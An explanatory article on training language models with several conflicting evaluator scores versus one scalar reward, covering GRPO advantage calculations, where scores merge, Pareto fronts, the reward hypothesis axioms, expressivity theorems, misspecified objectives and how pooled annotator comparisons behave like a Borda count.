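# Training on Several Conflicting Evaluators or on One Scalar Reward

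## How evaluators' scores become a training update

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it in the last stage of training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and to imitate examples of good answers. The model writes its own answers, evaluators score them, and the scores guide further changes to the model. People usually want an answer to be correct, safe, short enough to read and in a format that other software can use, but these qualities partly conflict. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) treats balancing several objectives as the default for general-purpose models. It gives the example of Kimi k1.5, whose developers added a weighted score for length to their other rewards.

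A developer can collect one number that rates an answer overall, called a scalar reward, or a list of numbers, one for each quality, called a reward vector. Both approaches produce a single model, so the numbers in a vector must be combined at some point. Much of the difference between the approaches is in the stage at which the numbers are combined, the rule used, and who chooses that rule.

### Policies and evaluators

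The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability, written π(y|x), to every possible response y, and it generates a response one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. An evaluator is anything that scores the response, such as a person or a program that checks a final answer against an answer key or runs code against tests.

An evaluator can also be a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe the usual training method. People rank several responses to the same prompt, typically four to nine, and each ranking is split into pairs. Training then adjusts the scores r so that σ(r(preferred) − r(other)) comes close to 1, where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.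 The formula uses only differences between scores, so a 3 from one reward model need not mean the same thing as a 3 from another, which matters when adding their scores.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model instructed to grade, often with a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria. In the standard setup that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of the verdicts divided by the total positive weight. The number of evaluators can differ from the length of the reward vector. In *STAGE*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one judge return 15 scores per response in a single query, from ethical compliance to creativity. Conversely, five reward models might all score the same entry of the vector.

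### From a score to a step

A score does not say how to change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour. Policy gradient methods get round this by working on the responses that the policy actually produced:

step ∝ average over sampled responses of [score of y × ∇ log π(y|x)]

The term ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. A high score produces a large step in that direction, and a negative score produces a step in the opposite direction. Raw scores make these updates noisy. If every response scores between 7 and 9, the update pushes all of them up, which obscures the useful differences between them. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the particular response helps reduce this noise without changing the expected step, because ∇ log π averages to zero under the policy. If the baseline is the policy's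 average score, the result is the advantage, which measures how much better the response did than average.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no such network. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, and the group serves as its own yardstick:

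Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

rᵢ is the reward of response i, and μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token in the response receives the same advantage. If all responses earn the same reward, all advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

Suppose one evaluator scores four responses for correctness and another scores them for brevity, each giving 1 for yes and 0 for no. The developer adds the two scores for each response and applies GRPO to the sums, which are 1, 1, 2 and 0. Their mean is 1. The squared deviations are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5, so the standard deviation σ is about 0.71.

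| Response | Correctness, brevity | Advantage from correctness alone | Advantage from brevity alone | Advantage from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right but long | (1, 0) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| B: wrong but short | (0, 1) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| C: right and short | (1, 1) | +1 | +1 | +1.41 |
| D: wrong and long | (0, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |

(Some implementations divide by G − 1 instead of G when they compute σ, which changes 1.41 to 1.22.) The update makes C more likely and D less likely. A and B contribute nothing to the update. One evaluator scored A high and the other scored it low, so the scores cancelled. The final column therefore doesn't distinguish A from B, or from a response that both evaluators scored as average.

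Two brakes usually accompany the update. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio before the policy generates fresh responses. The KL penalty works over the whole run. It charges the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually the one it started as, so that training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The reason for it is overoptimisation: past some point a learned reward keeps rising while real quality no longer follows. In PPO, developers usually subtract the penalty from the reward before computing advantages. GRPO puts it in a separate term, with β = 0.04 in the *DeepSeekMath* runs, so the advantages depend on the scores alone. The brake is optional: Wang and colleagues note that the developers of OLMo 3 and Magistral,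 two later reasoning models, dropped it. Where it is present, even a run with one scalar reward pursues two aims, and β is the exchange rate between them.

### Where the scores merge

Suppose the developer computes separate gradients for correctness and brevity instead of adding the two scores. Let g(A) be the direction that makes response A more likely, and likewise for B, C and D. Up to a common factor, the correctness gradient is g(A) − g(B) + g(C) − g(D), and the brevity gradient is −g(A) + g(B) + g(C) − g(D). Both gradients update the same parameters, so the developer still has to combine them. Adding them gives 2g(C) − 2g(D), the same direction as the summed reward. Taking the correctness step first and then the brevity step gives nearly the same result when the steps are small. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem, in which separate signals guide the same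 policy and someone has to decide how each contributes to a shared update.

With plain weighted sums and no further processing, it makes no difference where the evaluators' scores are merged, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The location starts to matter when there is a non-linear step between the possible merge points, such as dividing by a standard deviation, clipping, applying a threshold, or any rule that treats opposed gradients differently from aligned ones. The possible merge points are listed below in the order they occur.

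1. Inside one holistic evaluator. When people rank whole answers, each person weighs correctness against brevity privately, and the reward model learns the blend. A judge that reads an entire rubric and returns one mark does the same. Nobody writes the weights down, and nobody can read them off afterwards.

2. In the reward. Separate scores exist, and a formula turns them into one number before any further computation. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, define such a scalarisation in general terms as a map from a vector of M rewards to a single score. The commonest map is the weighted sum. According to Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, work with several rewards has generally added them up and applied GRPO directly, as in the table above. The person who sets the weights makes the trade-off, at least on paper.

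3. In the advantage. Liu and colleagues normalise each score within the group before adding, which for the four responses gives 0, 0, +2 and −2. The merger can also differ from token to token. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, start from the observation that a program checking the format of a tool call inspects only a few positions in the text, and direct each score's advantage towards the tokens it concerns.

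4. In the gradient. The developer computes one gradient per score and combines the gradients by a rule that can take account of their angle and length. Fang and colleagues, for example, remove the part of a secondary gradient that opposes the primary one. This preserves information that an earlier sum destroys, such as the opposed opinions on A and B, at the price of a separate gradient computation for each score.

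5. Over time. Scores take turns, and each turn starts from the parameters that the last one left behind. The developers of *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained first on human preferences, then on instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering. The order now does part of the work that weights do elsewhere. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, report that later stages rarely damage what earlier ones achieved, though they also added a step that trains the model on the strongest intermediate version for each domain, to recover losses. Their turns divide the work by domain, which is an easier case than two scores competing over the same response. Tong and colleagues admit scores one at a time and keep the earlier ones active, so within each stage they still need a weighted sum.

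6. After training. The developer produces several policies, or one adjustable policy, and someone chooses among the results. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) follows this plan: learn the whole set of best compromises, then let the decision maker select one. Under *SMOPD* (2026), each reward trains its own teacher model, and the balancing waits until a single student learns from all of them.

A method can merge rewards at more than one of these places, and one that moves the merging later may still do some of it earlier. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue against merging rewards before the update because it makes preferences compete within one gradient step. They train one sub-policy per reward, plus a shared one that represents failures, and blend the predictions with weights that the user can change when the model runs. For efficiency, however,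 all the sub-policies share one network and differ only in a short learned prefix. Each reward's sub-policy updates that shared network, so the rewards still combine in its gradient.

### Disagreement as trade-off and disagreement as error

Suppose one evaluator gives a response a 1 and another gives it a 0. If the first judges correctness and the second judges brevity, both may be right, because the answer can be correct but long. If both judge correctness, at least one is wrong. These two cases should be handled in nearly opposite ways, even though the scores are the same.

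One way to tell whether a disagreement between evaluators is a trade-off or an error is to imagine replacing each evaluator with a perfect judge of the quality it scores. If the perfect judges would still disagree, the disagreement is a trade-off, and more data won't settle it. Someone has to decide how much brevity, for example, matters relative to the other qualities. If the disagreement would disappear, it comes from error, and the remedy is better evidence or a combined score from several models (an ensemble) that discounts responses on which they differ. Averaging can cancel mistakes when two noisy scores measure the same quality, but when they measure different qualities, it sets how much of one can be traded for the other, even if nobody intended that.

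Anthropic's 2022 study of training on human feedback, as Wang and colleagues summarise it, contains both kinds of disagreement. The researchers collected one set of comparisons about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one set did worse than chance on the other. A single model trained on both sets learned both well, so one evaluator can learn conflicting qualities, as in the first place on the list. In a separate test, the researchers split their preference data into halves and trained a reward model on each. They then optimised policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training but diverged at high reward, where the first model's scores were too high. Since both models had learned from samples of the same judgements, the gap pointed to overoptimisation rather than a difference in values.

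The reason for a disagreement is not always clear, and it is hardest to identify when evaluators give only an overall verdict. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two language-model judges compared answers from a trained policy with answers from the untrained model, without a rubric. On science questions, one judge preferred the untrained model in about 1% of pairs and the other in about 90%. One of them may have misjudged the science, or they may have agreed on every fact but weighted thoroughness and concision differently. An overall verdict cannot distinguish these explanations, whereas a reward vector at least shows which entry the judges differ on.

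The same paper also has a case in which the source of a conflict is clear. One judge graded the same medical answers against two sets of criteria. Training had improved the policy according to the criteria specific to each case, but had made it much worse according to a set that physicians had written and that training never used. Because the judge and the responses were the same, the difference had to come from the criteria.

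### The Pareto front

With a scalar reward, either one of two policies has the higher expected reward or they tie. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a complete ordering. Using several scores removes that ordering, but policies can still be compared by Pareto dominance. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) defines one policy as dominating another if it is at least as good on every score and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal, and all such policies together form the Pareto front.

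In the medical experiment, coverage is the average score on the case-specific criteria, and appropriateness is the average score on the physicians' criteria. All three policies are based on the same small open model, Qwen3-4B.

| Policy | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 35.0 | 36.8 |

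The policy trained on grouped criteria dominates the one trained on the weighted sum because it scores higher on both coverage and appropriateness, so no weighted average of the two scores would rank the weighted-sum policy first. Compared with the untrained model, the grouped-criteria policy scores 8.4 points higher on coverage but 17.3 points lower on appropriateness. Neither dominates the other, so these two form the Pareto front, and choosing between them requires a judgement about how much each score matters. Under a weighted average, the untrained model ranks first if coverage has less than about 67% of the weight, and the grouped-criteria policy ranks first above that.

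A Pareto front drawn from finished runs covers only the policies already trained. A fourth policy with scores of 36 and 55 would dominate all three and be the only policy on the front. For the same reason, a drop in one score as another rises does not prove that the two qualities must conflict. The weighted-sum run gained 5.5 points of coverage and lost 28.1 points of appropriateness, but the grouped-criteria run started from the same model and gained more coverage while losing less appropriateness.

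## What a single reward and a list of scores assume about values

A developer who trains on a scalar reward has already judged, knowingly or not, how the two medical policies on the Pareto front compare. Reinforcement learning researchers have long debated whether one number can always express such a judgement. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed in 2004 that it can. According to his reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the learner receives.

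In that form the claim is too loose to prove or refute. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Outcomes are often uncertain, so the preferences also cover lotteries, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. Every policy produces such a lottery, so ranking the lotteries ranks the policies. They then list five conditions, or axioms, that the preferences must satisfy.

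### The five axioms

Four of the axioms come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

Completeness requires that, for every pair of lotteries, either one is better or the two are equally good. Someone who would be just as happy with an apple as with a banana meets this condition, but someone who has no view on how they compare does not. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether virtues such as justice and mercy are comparable. Philosophers often test for incomparability with a small improvement. If neither a just sentence nor a merciful one seems better, they might be exactly equal, in which case a slight improvement to the merciful sentence would make it the better one. If neither seems better even after the improvement, they were not equal, and completeness fails. A scalar reward can't represent incomparability,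 because any two numbers are either equal or ordered, but Pareto dominance can, because it leaves some pairs of policies unranked.

Transitivity rules out cycles. Someone who prefers a short answer to a medium one, and a medium one to a long one, must prefer the short answer to the long one. A natural way of comparing answers breaks this axiom. Suppose a developer prefers whichever of two answers wins on more qualities, and there are three answers:

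- P ranks first on correctness, second on brevity and third on tone.
- Q ranks first on brevity, second on tone and third on correctness.
- R ranks first on tone, second on correctness and third on brevity.

Q beats P on two qualities out of three, R beats Q, and P beats R. No set of numbers can reproduce that circle.

The independence axiom says that whatever two lotteries have in common should not affect which one a person prefers. A person who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. This axiom can conflict with fairness. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients, Ann and Bo, with equal need, and giving the dose to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bo. Independence then implies that flipping a coin between them is no better than giving the dose to Bo. Many people disagree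 because the coin gives both patients a chance, an objection the economist Peter Diamond made in 1967. Defenders of the axiom reply that "Bo wins a fair draw" and "the hospital picks Bo" are different outcomes, which may differ in value. This reply preserves independence, but the reward must then depend on how the hospital chose as well as on who received the dose.

Continuity requires that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a short safe answer, B a long safe answer and C an unsafe one. A developer who gives safety lexical priority over brevity will accept no loss of safety for any gain in brevity, so every gamble with some chance of C is worse than B. A gamble with no chance of C is just A, which is better than B. No gamble is therefore exactly as good as B. But if a scalar reward gives A 1, B 0 and C −M, the gamble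 breaks even with B when the chance of the unsafe answer is 1/(1 + M). With a penalty of 999, that chance is one in a thousand, and the reward favors the gamble over the long safe answer at any lower risk. No finite penalty reduces the break-even chance to zero.

This may not be a fault in scalar rewards. Strict lexical priority would require the developer to give up all brevity to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm, and few people follow such a rule. Still, the rule is coherent. Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that a ranked list of utilities, in place of a single number, can represent preferences that violate continuity but satisfy the other three axioms.

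Bowling and colleagues added the fifth axiom, temporal indifference. Suppose an assistant has an even chance of a good conversation or a poor one, and exactly one of them will open with a routine greeting. Without discounting, it should not matter which one, because the greeting adds the same value to either. With discounting, adding a step before two histories shrinks the difference in their value by a fixed factor. A preference for consistency violates the axiom. For example, "colour" and "color" are equally good spellings, but a writer who has used one should keep using it. The value of the later word depends on the earlier one, so a reward based only on the latest step cannot express this preference.

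By their theorem, preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ, each depending only on the current step, such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

and one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected u is at least as high. Here t is a single step, h is the history after it, and γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. The reward is unique apart from its scale. They also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

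The fifth axiom matters less in language-model training than the other four. Those four are enough to guarantee a utility function over whole histories, and the reward for a step can be the change in utility it causes. Computing this reward requires the full history up to that step. An evaluator that reads a complete response has that history, at least for that response, so it can easily penalize inconsistent spelling.

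Ordinary engineering goals can violate the first four. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose average safety score is not negative. Option A averages 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and option B averages 2 and −1. A is better because B misses the safety requirement. Suppose each is then mixed half and half with a third option that scores 0 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. The mixture with A averages 0.5 and 1.5, and the mixture with B averages 1 and 1. Both mixtures meet the requirement, so the mixture with B is better because it is more helpful. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a constraint violates continuity.

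How much trouble this causes depends on whose preferences are in question. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture on training with human feedback, Lambert argues that essentially none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions applies in that setting. Annotators' preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be cyclic when the choice is complex. Bowling and colleagues answer a similar objection by separating goals from behaviour, since people may act irrationally in pursuit of a coherent goal. That answer works for a developer who can state the goal, but it helps less when the developer has to infer the goal from the labels, because the fitting procedure returns a single number for every response whether or not the annotators were coherent. Abel, who worked on the theorem with Bowling, later counted the hypothesis among the field's unexamined habits in *Three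 Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024).

### What a weighted sum adds

The theorem allows any function from histories to numbers, as long as the numbers build up over time in the right way. The function doesn't have to be a weighted sum of qualities, so a developer who adds scores with fixed weights is making further assumptions. Objections to weighted sums are therefore often not objections to scalar rewards.

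With fixed weights, the exchange rate between qualities is constant. If a point of correctness has twice the weight of a point of brevity, it is worth two points of brevity whether the answer is rambling or already too terse. Enough brevity also makes up for any error, unless the brevity score reaches its maximum first.

A weighted sum also can't represent interactions between scores. Of the four responses scored for correctness and brevity, A is right but long, B is wrong but short, C is right and short, and D is wrong and long. If a user cares about brevity only when the answer is correct, suitable values would be 1 for A, 0 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D. A scalar reward can assign these values, but no weighted sum of the two scores can. Each pair, A and B or C and D, contains one correct answer and one short answer, so any weighted sum gives both pairs the same total, whereas the user's values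 total 1 for A and B and 2 for C and D.

### Harsanyi's case for weighted sums

The best argument for weighted sums comes from welfare economics. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group whose members have different preferences must, under certain premises, judge outcomes by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, state the premises as follows:

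- Each member's preferences fit a utility function, and the member cares about its expected value.
- The group's preferences fit a utility function in the same way.
- If every member's expected utility is the same under two lotteries, then the group is indifferent between them.

By the indifference premise, the group's utility can depend only on the list of the members' expected utilities. If two lotteries are mixed half and half, each member's expected utility is halfway between its values under the two lotteries, and so is the group's. A function that behaves this way under every mixture must be a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights could still be zero or negative unless we also assume that the group prefers whatever makes a member better off and nobody worse off.

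If the members are evaluators, the theorem seems to justify adding their scores as long as its premises hold, but each premise is open to doubt. Diamond directed the coin-flip objection at the group's utility function. Ann and Bo may each care only about their own chances, but a fair-minded hospital cares how those chances compare, so its preferences violate independence.

Another objection, from Amartya Sen, is that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function records how a person ranks gambles, which may not measure how well off the person is. The gap is wider for evaluators. If a judge marks answers from 0 to 10, nothing in the scores shows that a guaranteed 8 is as good as an even gamble between a 6 and a 10, and the theorem needs scores for which such statements hold. The theorem also does not supply the weights. Each utility function can be rescaled without changing the preferences behind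 it, so a weight of 2 means nothing until someone has fixed the scales.

The indifference premise is the weakest when the "members" are qualities of one answer. Compare two policies. One gives response A half the time and B the other half, so each answer is either right or short, but never both. The other gives C half the time and D the other half. Average correctness and average brevity are both 0.5 under each policy, so the premise implies that neither policy is better. But the user who cares about brevity only in correct answers gets an average value of 0.5 from the first policy and 1 from the second. The premise is easier to accept for separate people, since one person's welfare need not change the worth of another's, though some would still prefer that people fare well or badly together.

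### Which goals a scalar reward can express

Skalse and Abate extended Harsanyi's result to reinforcement learning. They considered goals that rank policies by their average total on each of several rewards. A scalar reward expresses such a goal if it ranks every pair of policies in the same order. They proved that if any scalar reward can express the goal, some weighted sum of the original rewards can too. Except in trivial cases, therefore, no scalar reward can express lexical priority, raising the lowest score, meeting as many thresholds as possible, or maximising one score subject to a minimum on another.

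Suppose we judge a policy by the lowest of its average scores. One policy averages 1 for correctness and 0 for brevity, and another averages 0 and 1, so the lowest score is 0 for both. If a coin toss at the start decides which policy to follow, both averages become 0.5, and the lowest score rises to 0.5. With a scalar reward, the mixture's average reward is halfway between those of the two policies, so it can never be higher than both.

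The impossibility result holds only if the reward must rank all policies correctly. If the developer only needs one chosen policy to rank highest, some scalar reward will do that, provided the policy always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter test because training seldom reaches the best policy, so a reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. When the developer is choosing from a finite list of finished policies, a large enough weight on safety reproduces lexical priority exactly. This stops working when differences in safety can be arbitrarily small.

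Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, instead asked for a reward that separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. In Miura's main example, an agent alternates between two states and has the same two actions in each. The two acceptable policies take different actions in the two states, and the two unacceptable ones take the same action in both. No scalar reward can make the acceptable policies the only optimal ones, for the same reason that the weighted sum above failed. The two acceptable policies together use each action once in each state, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same total value. If both acceptable policies have the highest value, both unacceptable ones must have it too.

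Two rewards with thresholds solve the problem. Miura gives +1 on one reward and −1 on the other whenever the agent takes the second action, and requires totals of at least 2 and −8. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that always takes the second action gets totals of 10 and −10, one that never takes it gets 0 and 0, and the two acceptable policies each get about 5 and −5. Only the acceptable policies meet both thresholds. More generally, Miura proved that rewards with thresholds can pick out any set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy behaves identically to an unacceptable one.

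This result gives only limited support for vector rewards. Miura's two rewards are one quantity with opposite signs, so the list does not represent two values. It puts a lower and an upper limit on how often the agent takes an action, and the extra expressive power comes from these thresholds. Bowling and colleagues add that this extra power requires breaking at least one of their axioms.

Some of the difficulty also comes from making the reward depend only on the latest step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), where the two-state example first appeared, attributes its impossibility results to that restriction. A reward that also depended on earlier steps could favor switching actions. It still could not express the goal of raising the lowest average score, because the expected reward of a mixture of two policies lies between those of the two policies, however much history the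 reward takes into account.

There is also no richer format that developers should simply adopt. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective, including scalar rewards, several rewards at once and formulas in temporal logic. In many pairs, each format could express goals that the other could not. The most expressive formats could express every goal that the formats ranked below them could, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these top formats is practical to optimise in general.

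### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

Most of the public argument about scalar rewards has concerned a bolder claim than Sutton's. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposed that maximising reward is sufficient to produce intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception, language and social skills. The argument depends on a rich environment, in which an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects might have to learn to recognise pebbles, navigate to beaches, understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that an agent may have several objectives, but held that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them. They considered maximising one cumulative reward the general problem, and thought a method for it would also cover special cases such as multi-objective learning.

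Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that Silver and colleagues were wrong to treat scalar reward as the general case. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors also handles scalars, but not the reverse. They also noted that weighted sums cannot select some of the best compromises, and that no scalar can represent a lexical ordering.

The point about generality is right, but a list of scores does not by itself pick an action. Vamplew and colleagues use a utility function to choose one, and if that function returns a single number for each outcome, the agent is again maximising a scalar. In that case, the disagreement is about when to combine the scores into one number.

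They also appealed to biology. Animals pursue food, water, safety and company through separate systems. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours. A single fixed formula would struggle to weigh these needs, since food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. But evolution is also the best example of what Silver and colleagues had in mind, because selection for reproductive success alone produced animals with many drives. Vamplew and colleagues conceded that an agent with a scalar reward might likewise develop internal rewards, but argued that building them in is more practical.

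Their practical arguments are stronger because they do not depend on any theorem. An agent that has learned about each reward separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, while an agent that has seen only the total cannot tell what went into it. When something goes wrong, separate scores also show which rewards the agent gave up to gain others. Silver and colleagues could accept all of this, since their claim was about where intelligence can come from, not how to specify human values.

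Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system turns all available resources into paperclips. They argue that an agent with explicit objectives for safety and ethics would carry less risk. That is plausible for the values those objectives cover, but any value they omit is as unprotected as it would be under a single reward.

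### What a list of scores assumes

The main attraction of a reward vector is that using one requires no assumption about exchange rates between the scores, but it does require assuming that the list is complete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens when the list is incomplete. In their model, a person cares about L qualities of the world but can include only some of them in the objective. More of any quality is better, but resources are limited, so the system eventually has to give up some of one quality to get more of another.

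They illustrate this with a content recommendation system. The person cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best attainable total is 20, with 5 of each. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system raises each of those to about 7.1 and leaves nothing for the other two. Its objective rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the real total falls from 20 to about 14.1.

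In that example the loss is limited, because neglected qualities stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can grow without limit if at least one unmentioned quality can fall far enough and if, loosely speaking, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The result holds for every fixed objective that omits any quality, even just one out of a hundred. It holds even when the evaluators make no mistakes, because the damage comes from moving resources to whatever the objective mentions.

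The theorem describes a system that optimises without end, so its exact conditions don't hold for real training that uses a KL penalty or stops early. The medical experiment still showed a similar pattern, since the quality that training never scored was the one that fell. Breaking a holistic verdict into separate scores can make this problem worse, because a list of scores covers only what someone thought to include, while a person comparing two whole answers may notice condescension or needless alarm without having a word for it.

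Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined two remedies. The first is to have the system hold every unmentioned quality constant. If it can, any gain on its objective is a real gain, but it is hard to protect qualities that nobody has listed. The second is to keep revising the objective. At each stage, the person names the qualities that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, lets the system improve them a little, and chooses again. This guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. If the system may waste resources, switching it off at once gives the best available guarantee. Combining the remedies, so that each round trades the quality that matters least for the one that matters most, leads to the best attainable state.

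A list of scores can also include too much, by rewarding things that matter only as means to a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose designers want it to reach a final goal worth M, but whose reward also gives M/20 for every step spent at a stepping stone on the way. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again, so its average reward for pursuing the goal is low. It therefore stays at the stepping stone and never leaves. Many entries in a typical reward vector, such as format, citations or visible reasoning steps, are also means to a goal.

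A list of scores also assumes that someone can measure each quality. In the recommendation example, revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely difficult. The qualities that are hardest to measure are therefore the most likely to be missing from a reward vector, and by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument, the system will sacrifice them for the ones that are easy to measure.

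Pareto dominance also assumes that more of each score is better, which is often false. Vamplew and colleagues describe how several signals, from taste receptors to sensors in the blood, regulate an animal's appetite for salt toward a balance rather than a maximum. Similarly, a language model's answer can be too short or too long. A developer can restore the assumption by scoring how close an answer is to an ideal length. But someone must then choose that ideal, which differs from question to question, and the choice builds part of the trade-off between brevity and thoroughness into the evaluator.

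Finally, using a vector of scores assumes that someone will settle the trade-offs between them. Vamplew and colleagues observe that the engineers who build a self-driving car are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers, and may not be responsible for its use. They propose a cycle in which the system learns a set of policies, an overseer selects one, and people review the results and adjust the choice. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh animal safety against production. The system should hand the decision to a human, or shut down if it cannot reach one. If the parrot flies straight into the machinery, there is no time for either, so the system has to act on some trade-off and people review the choice afterwards.

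### When annotators weigh qualities differently

Developers who train one reward model on many people's comparisons skip this step, because pooling the comparisons blends the annotators' private weights. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's weights or whether the annotator was told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. They proved that the usual training method makes the trade-off by ranking responses according to Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the other options, averaged over those options.

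Suppose a question has three answers: brief, medium and full. Sixty percent of annotators care mostly about brevity and rank the answers brief, medium, full. The other 40% want more detail without padding and rank them medium, full, brief. The table gives the share of annotators who prefer each row's answer to each column's.

| | Over brief | Over medium | Over full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
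| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Full | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority ranks the brief answer first, so it beats each of the others head-to-head. The medium answer gets the highest reward because it has the highest average. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted rewards are about 1.2 for brief, 1.5 for medium and 0 for full. The model therefore predicts that 58% of annotators prefer medium to brief, but only 40% do. More data won't correct this, because no set of three rewards fits all three head-to-head results.

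The medium answer wins because the comparisons include the full answer, which nobody ranks first. Without the full answer, brief beats medium by 60% to 40%. Medium might still be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but whoever decides which responses annotators see influences the outcome. Annotators can also influence it by misreporting their preferences. If the brevity group falsely reports that it prefers full to medium, the averages become 60% for brief, 50% for full and 40% for medium, and the group gets its first choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this incentive to misreport as a general weakness of the Borda count.

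Comparisons also omit how much each person cares. Suppose the brevity group values the brief, medium and full answers at 10, 1 and 0, while the other group values them at 0, 1 and 0.5. The average value is then 6 for brief and 1 for medium. If the brevity group's values are 1, 0.9 and 0 instead, the averages are 0.6 for brief and 0.94 for medium. Every annotator makes the same comparisons in both cases, but brief has the higher average in the first and medium in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone.

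Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Preference training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which spares the majority a small inconvenience but does serious harm to the minority who need the aid. The researchers also note that weighting preferences by their intensity is risky, because it gives more influence to people with extreme preferences.

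Disagreement that comes from error is much less of a problem. If hidden context acts as random noise, independent and with the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions the learned reward ranks responses by their average value. Pooling works well when annotators share a standard and sometimes make mistakes, but the result doesn't show when their standards differ.

The voting analogy is limited because the proof assumes a fixed, finite set of responses and annotators who compare every pair equally often. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relays the objection that a language model's possible outputs form a vast continuous space, and that the model itself changes while developers collect the data. In practice, annotators compare whatever responses the model happened to write, so a change in what it tends to write can change the learned ranking even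 if nobody's values change.

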